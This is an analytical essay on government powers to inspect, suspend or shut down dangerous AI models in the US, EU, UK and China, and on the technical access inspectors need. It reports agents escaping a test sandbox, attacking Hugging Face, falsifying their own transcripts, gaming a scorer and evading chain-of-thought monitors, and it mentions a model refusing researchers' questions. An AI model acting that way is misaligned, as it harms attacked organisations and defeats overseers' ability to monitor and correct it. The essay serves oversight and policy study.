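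On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on section 3252. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also conceded that Anthropic had no back door into its models once they were in military systems. The judge permanently blocked the measures, but accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

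On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The majority pointed to evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and to the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It did not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought FASCSA did. The words "any person" favour the majority, but the dissent has a point, because a supplier that openly negotiates limits on its product is not an obvious example of somebody who might "sabotage" it.

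On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now the FASCSA designation remains in force, although according to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting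 officer tells them to in writing.

None of this stopped Claude from running. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but it kept serving its other customers. Three months after the designation, it released Fable 5 to the public, and the government had to use export controls to get that model withdrawn. The Pentagon's complaint was that Claude might refuse to do something, whereas an emergency power over dangerous AI has to deal with models that do things they shouldn't.

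Shutting down Anthropic's public service might not have shut down the military's version, Claude Gov, either. The department uses Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, where Anthropic cannot directly see how it is used or technically enforce its usage policy. In an emergency, the department or its suppliers would have to switch it off.

### What the states can do

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority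 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (AGORA's copy of the law, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The state could argue that OpenAI had not designed the test to produce deception, but it would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk, so it is uncertain whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, which is the best-known loss of control so far.

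SB 53 does not allow the state to suspend a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. In November, according to CalMatters, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving state officials an emergency shutdown power, which is further evidence that they do not have one now.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An audit can uncover a problem a company missed or concealed, and may give a regulator better evidence than the company's own report. But it does not stop anything unless someone has the authority to act on its findings.

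The most forceful state action so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

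Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If he wins, a judge could presumably forbid certain tests until the company has better safeguards, which would amount to a suspension. This is the closest any of these state laws comes to a power to stop a model, and a court would hold that power rather than an official.

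The case also shows that a subpoena may achieve little. Bonta opened his investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and points to the technical and independent reports it published. Even if OpenAI did cooperate, the state was still arguing over basic records four months after the attack.

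| Power | Trigger | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: demand information, direct supply | A need connected with national defence | Days, or longer if the company resists | No express power to stop a model; most of the act needs periodic renewal |
| IEEPA: block transactions and demand records | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Hours | Poor fit for a domestic loss of control; exception for informational materials |
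| FTC: investigate, or ask a court for an injunction | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Weeks for documents; possibly days for a restraining order | The FTC must persuade a judge, and a dangerous model may break no consumer law |
| CAISI testing, the June executive order and the Accord | The developer's consent | Up to 30 days for a review before release | Officials cannot compel a test, a change or a stop |
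| Termination for convenience | The government's own interest as a customer | Immediate | Ends work under one contract only |
| Cloud suspension terms | A security risk or other breach, as the contract defines it | Minutes to hours | The cloud company decides, and the developer may have computers elsewhere |
| Supply-chain exclusion under FASCSA | A risk that someone may manipulate a product the government uses | Days | Other customers keep the model; a rehearing request is pending |
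| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 24 hours or 15 days to report | Penalties, but no power to suspend |
| California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws | Unlawful or misleading business conduct, or a public nuisance | Four months from the attack to the OpenAI suit | Only a court can order a change or a stop |

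## What can the EU, the UK and China order?

American officials have to act against a dangerous model indirectly, through export licences, consumer law or their own contracts. The European Union can act directly under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require the provider to take it off the European market. Britain has no such law, although members of both Houses of Parliament tried in 2026 to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. China can suspend a generative-AI service under rules from 2023.

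### How the Commission can act against a model

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces its rules for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These providers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

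An investigation would normally begin with a request under Article 91 for documents and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to the European Commission, each request must include its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. The Act sets no minimum period, so the provider could have weeks or, in principle, hours to respond. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

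To test a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. If it only wants to check compliance, it must also have found the provider's documents insufficient. That condition does not apply if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 92 does not mention weights, though the phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them. Access to weights matters because source code reveals little about what a model has learned.

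Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern. The European Commission's text of the article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this lets the Commission remove a model from the market without the evaluation it would need to demand a better filter. A court might well reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a judge would ask why a better filter was not enough.

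Under Article 93 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a provider can avoid an order by offering to fix the problem during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the offer binding by a formal decision.

Although Article 93 uses the word "requests", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one or refuses to provide information or access. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, so the penalty would probably come months after the refusal.

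### Can the Commission act overnight?

The Act's provisions on general-purpose models include no interim power for urgent cases, unlike the Digital Services Act. Article 70 of that law lets the Commission order interim measures against a very large online platform or search engine when users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the company has broken the law.

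The nearest substitute in the AI Act is an exception to a procedural right. Article 94 gives model providers the same rights that the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation gives manufacturers, including at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against them. An authority may act without giving them that time if a danger to health, safety or another legally protected public interest is too urgent to wait. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

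The Commission could therefore probably issue an Article 93 request within a day if it had good evidence of a threat to life. The provider could challenge the request in the EU's General Court, but this would not automatically suspend it. Evidence is the harder problem, because the AI Office would have to justify a withdrawal before it had time to evaluate the model.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. If an unreleased model did the same to a European company, its developer could argue that the Commission had no authority over the model. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and does not clearly cover an escaped agent.

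The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have used Article 93 to take a model off the market. Its use of the milder powers is harder to judge because the Act does not require it to announce a request for information. The public may learn of one only if an official or the company mentions it.

### High-risk systems and the stop button

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants, controlling critical infrastructure or working as part of a medical device. National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce most of these rules. Article 74 entitles them to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

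Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system controls the button. If diagnostic software starts giving dangerous advice, hospital staff should be able to stop it without asking anyone. The article does not give the government a way to stop the system remotely, and stopping the software in one hospital does not stop it in others.

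When national authorities find that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the EU AI Act's rules, Article 79 requires them to order the operator to correct or withdraw it. The deadline can be at most 15 working days, and authorities may set a much shorter one. If the operator fails to act, they can provisionally ban the system from their national market. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, so it could try to use Article 79 against a chatbot or agent sold by a frontier developer.

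For now, such a system has fewer requirements to breach. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both new dates. Until the duties apply, a national authority could find a system plainly dangerous and still struggle to name the high-risk requirement that it violates.

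### Britain's shutdown amendment

The British proposal began in the House of Commons with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. He worked on it with the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* campaign run by ControlAI, a group that wants stricter AI regulation. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let the government give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

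The Commons debated new clauses for the Bill on 16 June, and the Bill was in the House of Lords the next day. Sobel's clause was evidently not in the Bill by then, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version of the clause in the Lords in August. Their text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

Under the Lords version, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of an important computer network, whether or not the system acted autonomously, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The Secretary of State would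 have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in each House.

Sobel had placed duties only on the operators of data centres. Clement-Jones and Kidron added companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, which in theory could include an American developer serving British users from servers abroad. Both groups would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse regularly. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting.

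The drafting still needed work. A company that neglected these preparations would commit an offence, and the person responsible could go to prison for up to two years. But the clause does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself. It relies on further powers to close premises and turn systems off. A company could ask the High Court to cancel those measures or award compensation, although a numbering error ties this right to the subsection on prison terms. The clause also leaves unclear whether applying to the court would bring a stay.

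The government rejected the idea in September. A spokesperson told LBC that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (*UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). This is a fair point about the limits of a British order against a model hosted in Virginia, but a weaker argument against having the power, since a model may also run in a British data centre or work as an agent inside British companies. Ministers had not ruled out a narrower power. In early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

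### What the government proposed instead

On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation.

Commentators disagree about how much power the clause would give the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refuse. She argued that a developer could fall under the Bill as a "critical supplier" just because an energy company or data centre used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the clause too weak. As he describes it, the government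 could gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Both could be right, since a power can cover many companies and still apply only after something has gone wrong, but neither describes a power to shut a model down.

Smith mainly worries that regulation will reduce Britain's access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure fits her argument, but Britain had no general AI law, so something other than AI regulation must explain at least part of the UK's 7%.

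MPs were debating the Bill, with its new AI clause, in late November 2026. According to Miller, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister to name one incident that the clause would cover, and he replied that he might need to answer by letter.

The Bill would also let the Secretary of State issue directions on national security grounds. These directions could require regulators and the organisations they oversee to isolate high-risk systems that support essential services, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. Isolating those systems would protect potential victims of an attack but would not affect the AI model used to carry it out.

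### Emergency regulations and voluntary testing

A British government today would most likely use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws before Parliament votes on them. The monarch normally makes these emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if the usual procedure would cause serious delay.

An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need must be urgent. The Act defines an emergency by the harm it threatens, including "serious damage to human welfare", whether the cause is a flood, a virus or an AI agent. The relevant harms include loss of life and disruption to health services, energy and communications.

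Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including taking over property. They must be proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights, and courts can strike them down. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Anyone who breaks them faces at most three months in prison. Ministers did not use this power even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law instead.

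Clement-Jones told LBC that the government lacks a "clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". He has a point, since the 2004 Act does not mention AI and a company could dispute whether the conditions were met. But the Act's wording seems broad enough to support an order to a British data centre. The Act imposes no duty to prepare for such an order, so ministers could sign regulations in an afternoon and then find that nobody at the data centre knew which machines ran the model. The amendment's requirements for equipment, secure lines and rehearsals may have been its most useful part.

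British officials also have no legal right to examine a model beforehand. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on developers' cooperation. A Commons committee listed this lack of statutory access and the lack of any power to halt unsafe development among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's report *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training and suspend services, with the institute supplying technical evidence. In the Lords, Kidron proposed that certain AI services should need the institute's approval before release. Their makers would have to show that the services could not do things like evade shutdown or help terrorists attack infrastructure. That standard would be extremely hard to meet, because tests can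 rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Inspection and suspension in China

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with official inspections. They must explain where their training data came from, how much they used, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, shares responsibility for inspections with the police, the industry ministry and other departments. These agencies don't need a court order or a finding that the model is dangerous.

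Regulators can suspend a service only if there has been a violation. They first look to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If none fits, Article 21 allows them to issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. When providers discover a customer using the service for illegal activity, Article 14 requires them to take measures such as restricting or ending that customer's access, and to keep records and report the matter. If a service provided to China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

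The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without releasing it there, and the EU's Act might not either. The Cybersecurity Law applies more widely, to anyone who operates a network. During a security incident, the authorities can require network operators to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. With the State Council's approval, they can also temporarily restrict communications in a region to protect national security or public order.

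Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised penalties and added an article on AI, which provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks. The article creates no dedicated power to shut down a model, but officials may not need one because the older provisions are so broad. A company can challenge an order in court, but under Chinese administrative law a lawsuit does not normally suspend the order.

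Most of the publicly known cases in China involve unlawful content, missing registrations or consumer abuses. In June 2025 the CAC said that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 offending products, including apps and agents. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing made an AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days. Chinese regulators do suspend AI services, then, but small apps are much easier to stop than a leading model that thousands of businesses depend on. There appears to be no public case of China stopping a frontier model because its developer had lost control of it. China has, however, imposed large regional internet shutdowns. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months, years before the Cybersecurity Law existed.

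### A model that attacks hospitals

Suppose an American company's model, running as an agent on servers in the United States, is breaking into hospital networks in Germany, England and China and locking patients' records. Investigators have traced the attack to the company's service, but the company has not stopped it.

The Commission could demand the company's logs that day under Article 91. If it relied on the exception for urgent dangers, it could probably also require the company to withdraw the model from the European market. The company would risk a large fine if it refused. But a withdrawal would only end the model's supply within the EU, so if the agent were working for a customer in Brazil, the attack could continue even if the company fully complied.

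Germany's cybersecurity authority could do more for the hospitals. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires member states to let such authorities give large hospitals binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, so the authority could order them to disconnect the affected systems. The directive also covers cloud companies and data centres. If the model ran on European servers, the authorities of the country where the server operator had its main European base could instruct that operator directly.

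The UK's AI Security Institute could ask the developer to stop. Ministers could make emergency regulations the same day if the attack threatened serious damage to human welfare. That would be easy to show if ambulances were already turning back, and harder if one clinic had lost its booking system. Ministers could use the regulations to order hospitals to isolate their networks and internet providers to block the company's service. The regulations could also bind any British data centre that ran a copy of the model, but they would be very hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

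Chinese regulators could have telecoms operators block traffic from the company's servers within hours, though the agent might return through computers it had rented or broken into elsewhere. If the developer were Chinese, regulators could use the Cybersecurity Law's rules on incidents to order it to stop the attack. They could also send inspectors to get the logs and suspend the service for a serious violation. The State Council could approve cutting off communications in the affected region, but the hospitals would then be unable to reach their laboratories, suppliers or each other.

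## What technical access does an inspector need?

Article 92 of the EU AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both entitle inspectors to technical access, but neither specifies how much. An inspector who can only send prompts to a model may spend weeks testing it without learning why it misbehaved.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) names the different depths of access. It takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and other information about how a company built and used a model.

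### Four levels of access

Suppose a coding agent has started deleting the records of its own mistakes. With black-box access, an inspector can give the agent test tasks and see whether it deletes any records. A single deletion would prove that it can happen, but even ten thousand clean results wouldn't rule it out, because nobody can try every input and the behaviour may depend on a trigger the inspector hasn't thought of. The inspector also can't tell whether a clean result means the model behaved well or a separate filter caught the bad output.

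*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for any informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that such tests are useful but insufficient.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. In tests where the agent deleted nothing, the inspector might see how close it came to deleting something. But this access does not let the inspector retrain the model, so the inspector may miss an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed.

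White-box access can uncover such abilities. The inspector can see the model's weights and internal computations (called activations), and can fine-tune a copy, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If a little fine-tuning brings back what the developer deleted, the repair was shallow. The inspector can also calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, which often finds weaknesses that guesswork would miss.

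Examining a model's internals can also sometimes provide evidence that it doesn't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. These methods are imperfect, and nobody has yet worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

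Outside-the-box access, through internal test results and interviews with staff, might show whether the company learned of the deletions in March and ignored them, which the weights will not show. The training data might also show that some exercise rewarded the agent for a log without errors. But someone has to run the version in service today to find out whether it still deletes records, because documents cannot establish that.

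### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, has agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access to it, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards for the test, also took part.

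Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but could not tell which model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July but at first saw no connection to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Identifying the attacker required both companies' records, so an authority that could inspect only the victim might never have traced the attack to OpenAI.

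OpenAI's records also showed earlier warnings and how staff responded to them, neither of which a test of the model itself would have revealed. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff found similar activity after a security alert but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

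OpenAI also let three outsiders spend six days at its offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

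The investigators' two main sources were the agents' improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. METR could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ran a larger check, which put coverage at roughly 30%, and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some that METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

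Other inspectors could copy this check to test whether a company has handed over everything, rather than taking its word for it. The check is imperfect because OpenAI also supplied the messages.

The larger set changed the findings. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that a command appeared to return a result it had never produced. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and every case it saw was a small experiment. In a report released the same day, OpenAI said that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR read. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

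The reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

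Only OpenAI could examine the training, because the agreed terms kept METR from investigating how it had produced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that cheating had become more common over time, sometimes because the model had earned a reward for it. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. These findings are probably the best available evidence about what caused the behaviour.

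The investigators could not answer some questions because they lacked access. METR could not prompt the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, making it inaccessible even to its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test with one condition changed, which would have been the most direct way to check an explanation. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July.

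### What must exist before inspectors arrive

Inspectors can only examine records that someone has kept. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. When METR tested its method against known times, the estimates were usually within seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. Companies should store logs where the system being logged cannot alter them. Agents had administrator rights over the servers that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out.

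Inspectors also need saved versions of the model, which engineers call checkpoints. An inspector can compare them to find out when a behaviour first appeared and whether a repair removed it. Locking the research model away was a sensible way to contain it and preserved the evidence, but an investigator needs a way to run a locked model in isolation.

An inventory of running copies is just as important. OpenAI says staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 29 July they found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. An inspector who relied on the 23 July report would have missed it.

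Deep access also requires a secure room where inspectors can work with the model without taking anything away, and people whom the authority has vetted in advance. If background checks begin only after an incident starts, they may take longer than the incident. The company's staff also have to be available. METR, for example, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Finally, inspectors need a lot of computing power. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI agents to read most of them. This used an estimated $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI raised METR's speed limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. OpenAI also had to switch off filters that had interfered with the analysis because the material concerned hacking.

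### Reading a system and changing it

None of this requires a right to alter the model customers are using. Reading logs or activations doesn't change the system. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but an inspector can do it on an isolated copy and delete the copy afterwards. Casper and colleagues describe a setup where inspectors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the company then runs those tests on the real one.

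The law should separate the right to inspect an AI system from the right to change it, as the EU does by putting evaluation and corrective measures in different articles. An inspector who changes a live system may destroy evidence of how it behaved before. If the change causes a new fault, the company can also blame the inspector. A thief who steals an inspector's password can do less damage if it only allows reading. If an inspector finds that a system needs repair, the authority can order the company to repair it.

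### Can inspectors trust a model's written reasoning?

Much of what METR learned came from chains of thought, the notes in which a model works through a problem before acting. These notes were in one respect more reliable than the record of actions, because agents falsified the results of their commands but METR found no sign that they tried to falsify their reasoning. OpenAI says the notes described attempts at deception very explicitly. It also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about cheating.

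Later models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company has found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

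Models may sometimes evade monitoring without being told to. Astra's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, describes a test in which telling the model about a monitor could be enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers of a model repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

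If a model's notes describe cheating, an inspector should treat them as good evidence that it cheated, especially if the logs match. Notes that contain nothing suspicious are weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, and they become weaker evidence as models gain control over what they write. This makes white-box access more valuable, although white-box methods are not yet good enough to replace readable reasoning.

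### Audits, access on demand and embedded evaluators

A periodic audit is the simplest kind of inspection to organise. It can check whether a company keeps its logs and knows where its models are running, but it can easily miss a fast-developing problem. OpenAI dates the first post on the agents' original message board to 12 May, so an annual audit in April would have come too early to find it.

Access on demand lets inspectors concentrate on a particular incident, but they arrive after it has begun. OpenAI and METR agreed to terms on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack ended and four days after OpenAI stopped running the research model. METR's initial plan allowed two days on site. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An authority deciding whether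 to stop a model would probably have to rely on the narrower investigation.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice trouble earlier. In at least one trial, an outside tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. An evaluator at OpenAI with access to security alerts might have seen the warning of 27 June. But OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the test continue, so the evaluator would also have needed the right to report the alert to someone outside the company without asking permission.

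Embedded evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their view of what is normal. Rotating the evaluators and having someone else carry out the periodic audits would reduce this risk. For the few companies that build frontier models, the earlier warning that embedding provides seems worth the remaining risk. For smaller developers, audits and a right of access after an incident are probably enough.

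### Theft, trade secrets and dependence on the company

The most serious objection to deep access is that it could help someone steal the model's weights. The thief could run the model without any safeguards, and no later order to the developer would affect the stolen copy. Casper and colleagues answer that inspectors can do most white-box work without taking the weights off the company's servers, either through a restricted remote connection or in a secure room on site. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

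A remote connection needs careful design because an attacker could reconstruct the weights from some internal values, even if the system never released the weights directly. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers contest particular requests and get a ruling. They argue that with such safeguards, inspectors would pose about as much risk as employees, and perhaps less, because rival companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. The argument seems fair for a few vetted people in a guarded room, but it is less convincing for a permanent remote connection, which spies could attack just as they have exploited built-in wiretap access.

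Companies also worry about trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because source code reveals little about a system, but that is a reason to give inspectors more than the code. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts that forbid disclosure, and American law also restricts their conflicts of interest.

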